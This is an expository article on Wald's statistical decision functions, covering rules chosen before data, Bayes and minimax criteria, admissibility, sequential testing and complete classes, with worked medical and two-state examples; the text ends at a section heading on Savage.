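# Wald's Statistical Decision Functions: Choosing a Rule Before the Data and an Action After Them

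## Choosing a rule before the data and an action after them

Statistical decision theory studies how to choose an action when its outcome depends on unknown facts and data bear on those facts. Abraham Wald, a mathematician who came to the United States from Austria in 1938, gave the theory its general form between 1939 and 1950. In Wald's theory, a person chooses a rule before any data arrive, and the rule assigns an action to every result the data could show. Someone who already has the data only has to choose one action. Since the 1950s, statisticians and economists have disagreed about how these two choices relate and which one a sensible person should try to get right.

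Much recent work on the subject uses a medical case. A health planner must choose between two treatments for a group of patients. Doctors know the results of the standard treatment well. The other treatment is new, and the planner will see trial results before she decides. The economist Charles Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, notes that medical writers commonly recommend a fixed procedure in which the planner tests the hypothesis that the new treatment is no better than the standard one and switches only if the test rejects it.

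After seeing the trial report, the planner can ask which treatment is best given the result. She can also ask, before the report exists, which rule for assigning a treatment to every possible result is best. The hypothesis test is one such rule. Others are "adopt the innovation if at least 60 of the 100 trial patients recover" and "keep the standard treatment whatever the trial shows".

### States, actions and rules

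Suppose the standard treatment cures 50 of every 100 patients and the innovation cures either 70 or 40, but the planner does not know which. These two possibilities are the *states of nature*, here called the good state and the bad state. A state of nature is a complete description of the unknown facts that determine how each action turns out and how likely each possible trial result is. The *state space* is the list of all these states. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls this list subjective because the planner must draw it up herself from the states she believes could occur.

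Her *actions* are to adopt the innovation or to keep the standard treatment. *Welfare* is the numerical value of an action in a state, here the number of cures per 100 patients. *Loss* is the same quantity with its sign reversed. Statisticians after Wald mostly write in losses and economists mostly in welfare, but the two are equivalent. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, let loss depend on the true distribution of the observations and on the decision, and was interested in the simplest scale, on which a correct decision has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1. The planner's scale also distinguishes between errors of different sizes, since she forgoes 20 cures per 100 patients if she keeps the standard treatment in the good state but only 10 if she adopts the innovation in the bad state.

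The trial's *sampling distribution* gives the probability of every possible result in a given state. Suppose that the report can only be favourable or unfavourable. It is favourable with probability 0.8 in the good state and 0.3 in the bad state, so it is informative but can mislead. The planner knows both probabilities, although she does not know the state. Brown (2011), in a set of engineering lectures titled *A Mathematical Model for Hypothesis Testing*, stresses that the whole method depends on the assumption that these probabilities are known.

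A *decision function*, or rule, assigns an action to every sample that could occur. In medical applications it is also called a statistical treatment rule (Manski 2026, *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*). With two possible reports and two actions, the planner has four rules to choose from.

| Rule | Favourable report | Unfavourable report | Chance of adoption, good state | Chance of adoption, bad state |
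|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | keep | keep | 0 | 0 |
| Always adopt | adopt | adopt | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the trial | adopt | keep | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Defy the trial | keep | adopt | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Two of the four rules ignore the trial, and one does the opposite of what its result suggests. Wald's definition admits all four, and the later comparison eliminates the bad ones. Brown gives the general count of rules as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of possible observations. Kempthorne (2016), in *Decision Theoretic Framework*, uses the example of an oil prospector who sees one of two rock formations and can then drill, sell the rights or sell part of them. That makes three squared, or nine, rules, three of which ignore the rock. The count grows quickly with the number of possible observations. A trial that reports how many of 100 patients recovered has 101 possible results,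 so with two treatments there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rules.

As the last two columns of the table show, the action chosen by "follow the trial" is random before the report arrives, with probabilities that depend on the state. The action is random only because the report is, so once the report is in, the rule yields one definite action. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, makes this point and concludes that nearly every rule that uses data randomises the choice of action, even if unintentionally. A rule may also randomise on purpose, for example by selecting the innovation with probability one in ten after an unfavourable report.

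No rule in the table is best in both states. "Always adopt" does as well as possible in the good state, as does "always keep" in the bad one. To compare rules, Wald gave each rule one number per state, its *risk*, which is its average loss over the samples that state could produce.

### Three moments in time

When the planner chooses among the four rules, she knows neither the report nor the state, so the choice is *ex ante*. Once the report arrives, she knows, for example, that the trial went well, but still not whether the innovation cures 70 patients in 100 or 40. Choices at this point are *ex post*, even though the state is still unknown. She may learn the state later, perhaps after years of use. By then she has nothing left to choose, although she can work out how many cures a better-informed choice would have gained.

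Usage varies between papers. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, call the middle stage "interim" and reserve "ex post" for the time after all uncertainty has gone. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, use "ex post" for the time after the data. An "interim" choice in Lim and Park's paper is therefore an ex post choice in the sense defined above.

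### Priors, posteriors and Bayes's theorem

Before the trial, the planner may assign probabilities to the states. This distribution is her *prior*. *Bayes's theorem* is the formula for updating it with the data, and the resulting distribution is her *posterior*. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines prior and posterior similarly, as distributions before and after a study.

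Let her prior probability for the good state be 0.4. For two hypotheses the theorem, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out, gives the posterior after a favourable report as

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64.

The numerator is the probability that the state is good and the report favourable. The denominator is the total probability of a favourable report. The same arithmetic after an unfavourable report gives 0.08 / 0.50, or 0.16.

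The theorem gives only probabilities, so the planner also needs her welfare numbers to choose a treatment. At a probability of 0.64, the innovation cures on average 0.64 × 70 + 0.36 × 40 = 59.2 patients in 100, more than the 50 cured by the standard treatment, so she adopts it. At 0.16 the average is 44.8, and she keeps the standard treatment. The two treatments break even when the probability of the good state is one third. If she had counted every mistake as equally bad, as on Wald's scale of 0 and 1, the break-even point would have been one half. At a posterior of 0.4, she therefore adopts the innovation, while a planner with the same beliefs who counts all mistakes equally keeps the standard treatment.

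She has now chosen the best treatment for each possible result, and together these choices make up the rule "follow the trial". She would have arrived at the same rule by ranking all four rules before seeing the data, using the same prior. "Follow the trial" averages 54.6 cures per 100 patients, "always adopt" 52, "always keep" 50 and "defy the trial" 47.4. Manski notes in his paper on statistical inference that the two methods agree for any planner who has a single prior and can choose any rule.

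### When no single prior will do

The calculation depends on the prior probability of 0.4, which somebody has to supply. Sometimes it can come from earlier research. The FDA guidance describes a late-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, whose main analysis formally incorporated data from a previous trial of the same product. Scientific theory can also sometimes supply the prior. In *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, the statistician Jerzy Neyman (1962) gives an example from genetics in which Mendel's laws imply that an organism is a pure type with probability 1/3 and a hybrid with probability 2/3, before anyone has bred from it. But he regarded that example as special. The more usual problems on his list, which include medical diagnosis and the screening of chemical compounds against cancer, come without a prior. He thought that even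 treating the merit of an untested compound as a random draw seemed to require "some violence against common sense".

A planner in this position might say only that the probability of the good state is between 0.1 and 0.7. Her uncertainty differs from that of a gambler rolling a fair die, who can put an exact probability on every face. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty that a decision maker does not express by a single probability distribution. Daniel Ellsberg made it famous in 1961 with bets on an urn whose mix of colours the bettor does not know. Manski's paper on identification describes ambiguity as a situation in which no feasible action dominates all the others, so any choice is open to the objection that another might have done better.

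The data may or may not resolve her ambiguity about which action to take. If her priors for the good state range from 0.1 to 0.7, updating each by Bayes's theorem after a favourable report gives probabilities from about 0.23 to 0.86. The innovation's average then lies anywhere between 47 and 66 cures, and adoption is the better choice under some of her priors but not others. If her priors range only from 0.2 to 0.6, the better choice still depends on the prior before the trial, but either report settles it, even though she remains unsure of the probability. After a favourable report, every prior in the range gives a probability above the break-even point of one third, so she adopts the innovation. After an unfavourable report, every prior gives a probability below that point, so she does not.

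Dominitz and Manski describe a clinician who must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. Treatment is worth its side effects only if the probability of illness exceeds some threshold. If the clinician knows only that the probability lies between two bounds, one on each side of the threshold, she cannot tell which option maximises expected welfare, so she needs another criterion. The best-known criteria are based on the worst case, such as *minimax*, which makes the largest risk across states as small as possible.

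### Rules that bind and rules that a planner may revise

Much of the dispute over timing depends on whether the planner can go back on her rule, which is a separate question from how she chose it.

Some decision makers do have to commit to a rule before they see the data. Dominitz and Manski give the design of algorithms as an example. Someone who writes software to recommend treatments must decide how it will respond to every possible patient record before any records come in, and will not be there to reconsider each case. The designer's decision is the choice of a rule, so it is natural to judge the rule as a whole.

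The health planner may not be bound to her rule by any law or contract, in which case she can reconsider it after reading the report. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that the ex ante view is controversial in such cases, where it seems sensible to wait for the data. Bayesians object in particular to judging a procedure by what it would have done with samples that could have occurred but did not. Frequentist statisticians, who judge a procedure by how it performs over repeated samples, have no ready substitute for the ex ante view because their theory does not cover how to evaluate procedures after the data are in.

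Much of practice falls between these extremes. According to the FDA guidance, the design of a clinical trial includes criteria for success that the investigators specify in advance. These criteria resemble a rule, but how strongly they bind depends on the consequences of departing from them. Lim and Park imagine a drug regulator that publishes its conditions for approval but then rejects a drug whose trial data meet all of them. They also imagine a researcher who files a plan before the analysis promising to use a flexible estimation method, then finds the estimate too noisy and switches to a method with stronger assumptions. Both cases are examples of *dynamic inconsistency* if the regulator and the researcher had fully specified their responses beforehand. A way of choosing is *dynamically consistent* when the action that the best plan assigns to the observed data is still among the best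 actions once those data arrive.

Such reversals sometimes come from weakness of will or a careless plan. The regulator may have left something out of its published conditions, and then the remedy is a better list. The harder case is a reversal that occurs even though nothing was overlooked. A planner lists every possible report, ranks the rules by a criterion she has thought about and accepts, and picks the rule that is best as a whole. When one of the listed reports arrives, she would rather take the other action than the one her rule assigns to it.

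## Wald's statistical decision functions, 1939 to 1950

Wald took the idea of judging a whole procedure, rather than a single conclusion, from the theory of hypothesis tests. Jerzy Neyman in Warsaw and Egon Pearson at University College London had built that theory a few years before Wald reached New York. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, began with a disagreement between two French mathematicians. Joseph Bertrand thought no test based on probability theory could reliably show that a cluster of stars forms a real system and did not arise by chance. Émile Borel thought such a test could succeed if the statistician chose a suitable feature of the data.

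Neyman and Pearson sided with Bertrand about any particular cluster, arguing that no test based on probability can by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They sided with Borel about a different aim, finding "rules to govern our behaviour" that keep a person from being wrong too often in the long run. In their example, the statistician computes a number x from the data, rejects the hypothesis if x is above a fixed limit, and accepts it otherwise. She does not know whether she was right in any one case, but she can often prove that she will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times. She may also have evidence that she will reject false ones often enough.

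A *type I error* is the rejection of a true hypothesis, and a *type II error* is the failure to reject a false one. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between them with Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on how dangerous released criminals are. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them.

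In *On the Principles of Statistical Inference* (1942), the printed version of lectures he gave at the University of Notre Dame in February 1941, Wald explains what Neyman and Pearson added to earlier practice. Suppose a statistician has measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and wants to test whether its mean is zero. The classical test rejects the hypothesis when the average of the measurements is far from zero, with the limit set so that a true hypothesis has a 5 per cent chance of rejection. But infinitely many other sets of samples also have a total probability of 5 per cent when the mean is zero, and the classical theory gave no reason to reject on this set rather than another. Neyman and Pearson supplied a reason by choosing, among tests with the same type I error rate, the one with the lowest type II error rate.

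Neyman called this outlook *inductive behaviour*, a term he introduced in 1937. In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, Neyman (1957) argued that research ends with an act of will, a decision to behave in a certain way, which nobody can deduce from the data. Belief does not settle the decision either. Neyman bought insurance for a pleasure trip by air even though he was firmly convinced that the plane would not crash. He thought that scientists should compare rules by their *performance characteristics*, the probabilities that each rule leads to each action in each possible state. For a new vaccine, these include how often a rule leads to mass vaccination when the vaccine is dangerously toxic, and how often it leads the authorities to abandon a vaccine that would protect 95 per cent of children. The adoption probabilities given earlier for the health planner's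 four rules in the good and bad states are performance characteristics.

In his 1962 survey, Neyman wrote that the decisive step of the 1930s was recognizing that an action based on random data is itself random. Statisticians of the time were used to random numbers, but many found a random "decision" hard to grasp. Neyman thought the work that began with this step culminated in Wald's.

### Testing and estimation as one problem

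By 1938 statisticians had one body of theory for tests and another for *estimation*, which means finding a good value for an unknown quantity such as a cure rate. Harold Freeman, who took a course from Wald in the 1940s, writes in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008) that others must have seen both as cases of decision under uncertainty, but that Wald was the first to formally treat them that way. Wald did so in his 1939 paper *Contributions to the Theory of Statistical Estimation and Testing Hypotheses*. Jacob Wolfowitz, his student and closest collaborator, judged it "probably Wald's most important single paper", according to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*. The paper includes the ideas of loss, risk, Bayes rules, minimax rules and admissibility, although Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, notes that Wald did not yet use all of these names.

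The 1939 paper covered only problems in which a fixed number of unknown parameters determines the distribution of the data. In his lectures Wald removed that restriction and gave examples that are neither tests nor estimates. In one, a manufacturer who must keep the quality of a product between two limits wants to know whether it is now below, between or above them. Wald pointed out that estimating the quality and seeing where the estimate falls would not be the best procedure by the standards of his theory. In another example, an investigator has measured several groups and wants to decide which group averages are zero. With p groups, she must choose among 2^p possible answers.

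Wald's general problem was to use a sample to choose one hypothesis from any given collection. A procedure for choosing divides all possible samples into regions, one for each hypothesis. Wald observed that this division is equivalent to a function that assigns a hypothesis to every sample, and he called it the *statistical decision function*.

To compare these functions, Wald needed to know how much each mistake matters. He expressed this with a loss function, which he called the *weight function*. He did not think its values could come from mathematics or statistics, because they depend on the purpose of the investigation. In industrial production they could often be sums of money. The idea of a loss function was more than a century old. Neyman's 1957 paper quotes Carl Friedrich Gauss, who compared estimation to a game of chance in which a player can only lose. Gauss chose the square of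 the error as the loss because it was simple, and he admitted that the choice was partly arbitrary. Laplace had used the size of the error without squaring it.

Write s for the state, X for the random sample, d for the rule and L for the loss. The rule takes the action d(X), and its risk in state s is

R(s, d) = E_s[L(s, d(X))].

E_s is the average over all possible samples, each weighted by its probability in state s. The average includes samples the decision maker will never see, since only one will occur.

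One rule is better than another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule is better. Wald's first principle was to choose an admissible rule, and he thought hardly any argument could be made against it. But many rules are usually admissible, each with lower risk than the others in some states and higher risk elsewhere, so he needed a second principle.

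If the decision maker has a prior, she can average the risks. With prior probabilities π(s), a *Bayes decision rule* minimises

r(π, d) = the sum over all states of π(s) × R(s, d).

A statistician with no prior can choose a minimax rule, one whose maximum R(s, d) is smallest. Wald called such a rule "best" in his lectures.

### Four rules and their risks

To illustrate these definitions, suppose the state is either 0 or 1 and a decision maker must choose action 0 or 1. Her loss is 0 if the action matches the state and 1 if it does not. Before she acts, she sees a signal of 0 or 1, which matches the state with probability 0.7 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. The risk of a rule in each state is therefore the probability that it leads to the wrong action.

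| Rule | Action on signal 0 | Action on signal 1 | Risk in state 0 | Risk in state 1 | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follow the signal | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Defy the signal | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Following the signal has lower risk than defying it in both states, so "defy" is inadmissible. The other three rules are admissible. "Always 0" makes no mistakes in state 0, "always 1" makes none in state 1, and "follow" has the smallest maximum risk of the four, at 0.3.

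She can do better than 0.3 if she is willing to randomise. Suppose she takes action 0 whenever the signal is 0, and on signal 1 takes action 1 with probability q and action 0 otherwise. In state 0 she makes a mistake only if the signal is 1, which happens with probability 0.3, and she then acts on it. Her risk there is 0.3q. In state 1 she acts correctly only if the signal is 1 and she acts on it, so her risk is 1 − 0.9q. As q rises from 0 to 1, the risk in state 0 increases and the risk in state 1 falls. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

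0.3q = 1 − 0.9q, so q = 1/1.2 = 5/6.

At q = 5/6 the risk is 0.3 × 5/6 = 1/4 in state 0 and 1 − 0.9 × 5/6 = 1/4 in state 1, so the maximum risk falls from 0.30 to 0.25. She could carry out this rule by rolling a die before the signal arrives, using "always 0" if it shows a six and "follow" otherwise.

The calculation so far has compared only rules that always take action 0 on signal 0. To show that no rule has a maximum risk below 1/4, we can assign a prior probability of 3/4 to state 0 and 1/4 to state 1. The average risk of "always 0" is then 1/4. The average risk of "follow" is 3/4 × 0.3 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.225 + 0.025, which is also 1/4. "Always 1" and "defy" both average 3/4. A randomised rule is a mixture of these four, so its average risk is also at least 1/4. A rule's maximum risk is at least as large as its average risk, so every rule has a maximum risk of at least 1/4. The rule with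 q = 5/6 has a maximum risk of exactly 1/4, so it is minimax.

The prior with 1/4 on state 1 is also the *least favourable prior*, the one under which the best rule's average risk is highest. If p is the prior probability of state 1, "always 0" has average risk p and "follow" has average risk 0.3 − 0.2p. "Always 0" is best when p is below 1/4, and "follow" is best when p is between 1/4 and 7/8. Above 7/8 the best rule is "always 1", with average risk 1 − p. The lowest attainable average risk therefore rises to 1/4 at p = 1/4 and then falls.

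Bayes's theorem shows why the minimax rule can randomise after signal 1 and still be a Bayes decision rule. With a prior of 1/4 on state 1, the joint probability of state 1 and signal 1 is 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.225, and that of state 0 and signal 1 is 3/4 × 0.3 = 0.225. The two states are therefore equally likely after signal 1, so a Bayesian with this prior is indifferent between the two actions. After signal 0 the probability of state 1 is 1 in 22, so she always takes action 0.

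The least favourable prior depends on the losses and on how accurate the signal is, and it need not describe anyone's beliefs. If the decision maker had no signal, the least favourable prior would put 1/2 on each state, and the minimax rule would be to toss a coin.

### The set of attainable risks and the game against nature

Each rule in the example can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its risk in state 0 on the horizontal axis and its risk in state 1 on the vertical axis. "Always 0" is at (0, 1), "follow" at (0.3, 0.1), "always 1" at (1, 0) and "defy" at (0.7, 0.9). If the decision maker picks one of two rules by lottery, her risk in each state is the average of their risks weighted by the lottery's probabilities, so the lottery's point lies on the straight line between their points. Lotteries over all four rules extend the set of attainable risks from these four points to the whole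 quadrilateral with these corners. This larger set is *convex*, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its points.

The admissible rules lie along the lower left boundary of the quadrilateral, which runs from "always 0" down to "follow" and then across to "always 1". A mixture of two admissible rules can be inadmissible. For example, a coin toss between "always 0" and "always 1" has risk 0.5 in each state, and "follow" has lower risk in both.

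A Neyman–Pearson test of the hypothesis that the state is 0 also lies on this edge. If the tester limits type I errors to 5 per cent, her best rule is to take action 1 one sixth of the time when she sees signal 1. Her risks are then 0.05 in state 0 and 0.85 in state 1. Wald pointed out that when a uniformly best test exists at every type I error rate, the loss function affects only which of these rates the minimax rule has. A tester who adopts 5 per cent by convention does not have to state how much worse one error is than the other. In the example, a minimax decision maker would choose the same test if the loss from wrongly taking action 1 were 17 times the loss from wrongly taking action 0, since 17 × 0.05 = 0.85.

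Wald interpreted the minimax problem as a game in which the statistician chooses a rule and nature chooses a state. The risk is the statistician's loss and nature's gain, so the game is *zero-sum*. Schneeweiss explains that nature's *mixed strategies*, which are lotteries over states, are the prior distributions.

The order of moves does not matter if both players can randomise. If the decision maker in the example announces her rule first and an opponent then picks the worst state for her, she loses 0.25 on average with the minimax rule. If the opponent instead announces a lottery over states first and she then picks the best rule against it, the opponent can still make her lose 0.25 on average by using the least favourable prior. If she could use only the four rules in the table, she would lose 0.30 moving first and 0.25 moving second, and the game would have no equilibrium. Randomising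 over the rules removes this difference because it makes the set of attainable risks convex.

John von Neumann had proved the general minimax theorem for finite games in 1928. Freeman's encyclopedia entry notes that opinions differ on how much Wald's 1939 paper owed to it. The link became explicit after von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. Morgenstern had headed the institute in Vienna where Wald worked on business cycles before he emigrated. Schneeweiss thinks the book certainly influenced the final form of Wald's theory, though the main ideas were already in the 1939 paper. Wald (1945), *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, dealt specifically with minimax rules.

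Schneeweiss gives two cases from Wald's work in which a statistician does not need to randomise. The first is a problem with finitely many states and actions and data that vary continuously, where a detail of the data, such as a late decimal place, can replace the random draw. The second is estimation with a convex loss, such as squared error, where a statistician who would have drawn her estimate at random does at least as well by reporting the mean of the distribution she would have drawn from.

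### Deciding when to stop

During the war Wald worked for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which studied military problems, including how to inspect goods such as ammunition. An inspector who plans to test a fixed number of shells may find early on that nearly all are defective, and testing the rest then seems wasteful. Schneeweiss traces the problem to Milton Friedman and Samuel Wilks of a group at Princeton, while a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman, drawing on Friedman's memoirs, traces it to Friedman and W. Allen Wallis at Columbia. Wald found a general solution in 1943. The work was secret at first, and the journal version, Wald (1945), *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, appeared in June 1945.

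In Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, the inspector takes one observation at a time. After each one, she divides the probability of all the data so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other. She stops and accepts the first hypothesis if this ratio reaches an upper limit A, or the second if it falls to a lower limit B. Otherwise she takes another observation. For a type I error rate α and a type II error rate β, Wald showed that the limits A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α) are close enough for practical use.

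Suppose the decision maker in the two-state example can see as many independent signals as she likes and wants both error rates to be about 5 per cent. The limits are then 19 and 1/19. Signal 1 has probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 0, so each one multiplies the ratio by 3. Signal 0 has probability 0.1 in state 1 and 0.7 in state 0, so each one divides the ratio by 7. If the first three signals are all 1, the ratio reaches 27 and she stops and takes action 1. If the first two are both 0, it falls to 1/49 and she stops and takes action 0. She samples for longer when the signals are mixed.

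At first Wald could prove only that the sequential probability ratio test came close to needing the fewest observations on average. In 1948 he and Wolfowitz used decision theory to prove that no test with error rates as low needs fewer on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. They introduced a prior, a loss for each mistake and a cost for each observation, and showed that for any prior, suitable losses and costs make the sequential test a Bayes rule. If a rival test had error rates no higher and needed fewer observations on average under one hypothesis, it would have a lower average cost under a prior that put nearly all its weight on that hypothesis. This is impossible, because no rule has a lower average cost than a Bayes rule under its own prior.

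Wald used the same approach to make the decision to continue sampling part of the rule. In his later work, a decision function specifies, after every possible sequence of observations, whether to stop and, if so, which action to take. The risk of such a rule is the expected loss from the final action plus the expected cost of the observations. The decision maker still chooses the whole rule before the first observation, but there are many more points at which she might want to change her mind.

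Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the same choice stage by stage. At each stage the decision maker can act or buy more information, so a signal's value includes the value of later signals it might lead her to buy. In the two-state example with a prior of 1/4 on state 1, a single signal is worth nothing, because the lowest average loss is 1/4 with or without it. But if she can buy a second signal whenever the first is 1, her average loss falls to 0.115. She buys the second signal 45 per cent of the time, so she buys 1.45 signals on average. The plan is worthwhile if each signal costs less than about 0.093, where a mistake costs 1.

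### Complete classes

In the two-state example, the admissible rules are easy to find by drawing a picture. Most real problems have far too many states and rules for that, so Wald looked for a general way to narrow the choice. A class of rules is *complete* if, for every rule outside it, there is a better rule inside it. It is *essentially complete* if, for every rule outside it, there is a rule inside it that is at least as good in every state. A decision maker loses nothing by restricting herself to an essentially complete class, whatever criterion she uses to choose within it, as long as the criterion never favours higher risk.

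Wald published two papers on the subject in 1947. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* showed that, under fairly weak conditions, the Bayes decision rules for all possible priors form such a class. *Foundations of a General Theory of Sequential Decision Functions* set out a theory that also covered rules for when to stop sampling.

When the number of states is finite, a graph of the attainable risks shows the main idea of the proof. Each admissible rule has a point on this graph. The points that are lower in one state and no higher in the other form a region below and to the left of it. None of them is attainable, because any rule with such risks would be better. This region and the set of attainable risks are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line through the admissible rule's point separates them. The line, called a *supporting line*, touches the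 attainable set from below.

The region to the lower left extends without limit downwards and to the left, so the line cannot slope upwards. Its equation must therefore have the form

w₀ × (risk in state 0) + w₁ × (risk in state 1) = constant,

where neither weight is negative. Dividing both weights by their sum turns them into probabilities, and these probabilities are a prior. Every attainable point lies on the line or above it, so no rule has a lower average risk under this prior than the rule at the marked point. An admissible rule is therefore a Bayes decision rule for at least one prior. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent takes the place of the line.

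In the example, the supporting line along the edge between "always 0" and "follow" has weights in the ratio 3 to 1, which corresponds to a prior probability of 1/4 on state 1. Every rule strictly between those two corners, including the minimax rule and the 5 per cent test, is a Bayes rule only for that prior. Many supporting lines touch the set at the "follow" corner, so "follow" is a Bayes rule for every prior that puts between 1/4 and 7/8 on state 1. An observer who saw someone follow the signal could say only that her choice was consistent with some prior in that range.

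The converse of the theorem can fail, because a Bayes rule can be inadmissible if its prior gives some state a probability of zero. Suppose the signal were always correct in state 0. A decision maker certain of state 0 would then regard "always 0" and "follow" as equally good, although "follow" is much better in state 1. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, studied the smallest complete class for problems with finitely many distributions and decisions.

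A decision maker who assigns no prior probabilities to the states can still use the theorem, because for any rule that is not a Bayes rule, there is a Bayes rule that is at least as good in every state. Schneeweiss notes that this is why Bayes rules became central to Wald's theory, even where the state is not random or its prior is unknown.

### What the 1949 paper dropped

The picture of a line touching a convex set carries over to infinitely many states only under further conditions. The 1947 theory assumed seven, but common statistical problems often did not satisfy them all. Wald's 1949 paper in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* therefore proved the main results again under weaker conditions.

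One of the original conditions was that the set of possible distributions be *compact*. Roughly, this means that a sequence of distributions from the set cannot go off to infinity or converge to something outside the set. The set of normal distributions with variance 1 is not compact, because the mean can be any number. Wald acknowledged that in practice a statistician can often restore compactness by limiting the mean, but he wanted to remove the condition from the theory. For discrete data, such as counts, he dropped it. For continuous data he replaced it with *separability*, which requires only that some countable list of distributions comes arbitrarily close to every distribution in the set.

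He also dropped the assumption that loss changes continuously with the true distribution. This assumption had excluded the standard problem of testing whether a mean is exactly zero using his simple scale of 0 and 1. If a statistician accepts that hypothesis, her loss is 0 when it is true and 1 when the mean differs from zero by any amount. Wald also omitted a condition on the set of distributions and another on the rules available to the statistician, and he relaxed the restrictions on the cost of observations.

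The paper starts with theorems about zero-sum games and then applies them separately to discrete and continuous data, because Wald had found no simple way to combine the two cases. Its new results included a proof that minimax rules exist under rather weak conditions. Schneeweiss describes a version of these conditions that is easier to state. Suppose the loss is bounded and the set of actions is compact, where two actions count as close if their losses are nearly equal in every state. Then a minimax rule exists, and so does a Bayes rule for every prior. If there is also a least favourable prior, the minimax rule is a Bayes rule for that prior.

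Some problems, however, have no least favourable prior. Suppose a statistician sees one draw from a normal distribution with variance 1 and estimates its mean, with squared error as the loss. If she reports the draw itself, her risk is 1 whatever the mean is, and no rule has a smaller maximum risk. A normal prior centred on zero with variance v gives a best average risk of v/(1 + v), which is 0.9 for v = 9 and 0.99 for v = 99. This average approaches 1 as v grows, but no prior reaches it. Reporting the draw is therefore a limit of Bayes rules but not itself a Bayes rule, and complete class theorems for such problems must include these limits.

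### How far Wald defended minimax

Wald's book *Statistical Decision Functions* appeared in 1950 and brought together the work on Bayes and minimax rules, complete classes, sequential sampling and games. Wald died in a plane crash in India that December, while on a lecture tour. Freeman credits the book and the papers before it with making American statistics more mathematical than British statistics, where Fisher's more intuitive approach had greater influence. Freeman also says Wald stated his problems so broadly that the work was often hard to read.

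Wald never made strong claims for the minimax criterion. In his 1941 lectures he accepted that minimising average risk would be very reasonable for someone who could express her prior confidence in numbers. But he doubted that anyone could construct a meaningful prior, so he wanted a definition of "best" that did not need one. He called the minimax definition "very reasonable" but "not the only possible one", and suggested that rules that minimise an average of the risks might also deserve study.

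Wald's main argument for minimax was that, under certain restrictive conditions, a minimax rule has the same risk in every state. The statistician then knows her exact risk without knowing the state. Wald compared this with *confidence intervals*, ranges computed from data so that they contain the unknown value with a fixed probability, such as 95 per cent, whatever that value is. Statisticians regarded this property as very important, and he thought constant risk had the same appeal.

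The argument has limits. Constant risk is not a general feature of minimax rules. If the two-state example had a third state in which neither action cost anything, the same rule would be minimax, with risks of 1/4, 1/4 and 0. And where the risk is constant, the price can be high. The book includes the problem of estimating a proportion, such as the share of patients whom a treatment cures, with squared error as the loss. The usual estimate from N patients is the number of cures X divided by N. The minimax estimate is

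(X + √N/2) / (N + √N).

With 100 patients, this amounts to adding five imaginary cures and five imaginary failures to the data, which pulls the estimate towards one half. The minimax estimate has the same risk, 1/484 or about 0.0021, whatever the true cure rate. The usual estimate's risk is highest, at 0.0025, when the true rate is 50 per cent, so the minimax estimate is better in the worst case. But if the true rate is 10 per cent, the usual estimate's risk is 0.0009, less than half that of the minimax estimate.

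The minimax estimate compares less well with the usual one as the trial grows. For 10,000 patients it is better only if the true cure rate is between about 43 and 57 per cent, and even at 50 per cent it lowers the risk by just 2 per cent. At a true rate of 10 per cent its risk is 2.7 times that of the usual estimate. The least favourable prior is centred on one half, and its standard deviation falls from about 0.15 for 100 patients to 0.05 for 10,000. A planner who used this prior would therefore act as if enlarging her trial had made her more confident, before seeing any results, that the treatment cures about half of all patients.

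An early reviewer of the book found it very hard to believe that the minimax estimate was superior in such a case, and expected minimax rules to be of little interest in statistics. He valued the book mainly for its complete class theorem. He thought most statisticians have a vague idea of which states are more likely, which is less than the full prior a Bayes rule needs but more than the minimax criterion uses. In 1950 Wald himself said only that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" for statisticians without a prior to behave as if nature were trying to maximize their risk.

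## Savage, regret and why the two timings agree for Bayesians, 1951 to 1961

The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* asked the statistician Leonard J. Savage to go beyond an ordinary review of Wald's 1950 book and explain the new theory informally. Savage had worked in the same wartime group at Columbia as Wald. He wrote the paper before Wald died, and it appeared in 1951. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) describes how Savage replaced Wald's technical vocabulary with acts, consequences and states of the world, and began with the problem of whether to carry an umbrella. Savage called minimax the only rule of comparable generality since Bayes's, published in 1763, but he thought it was indefensible as Wald had stated it.

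### A worst case that data cannot improve

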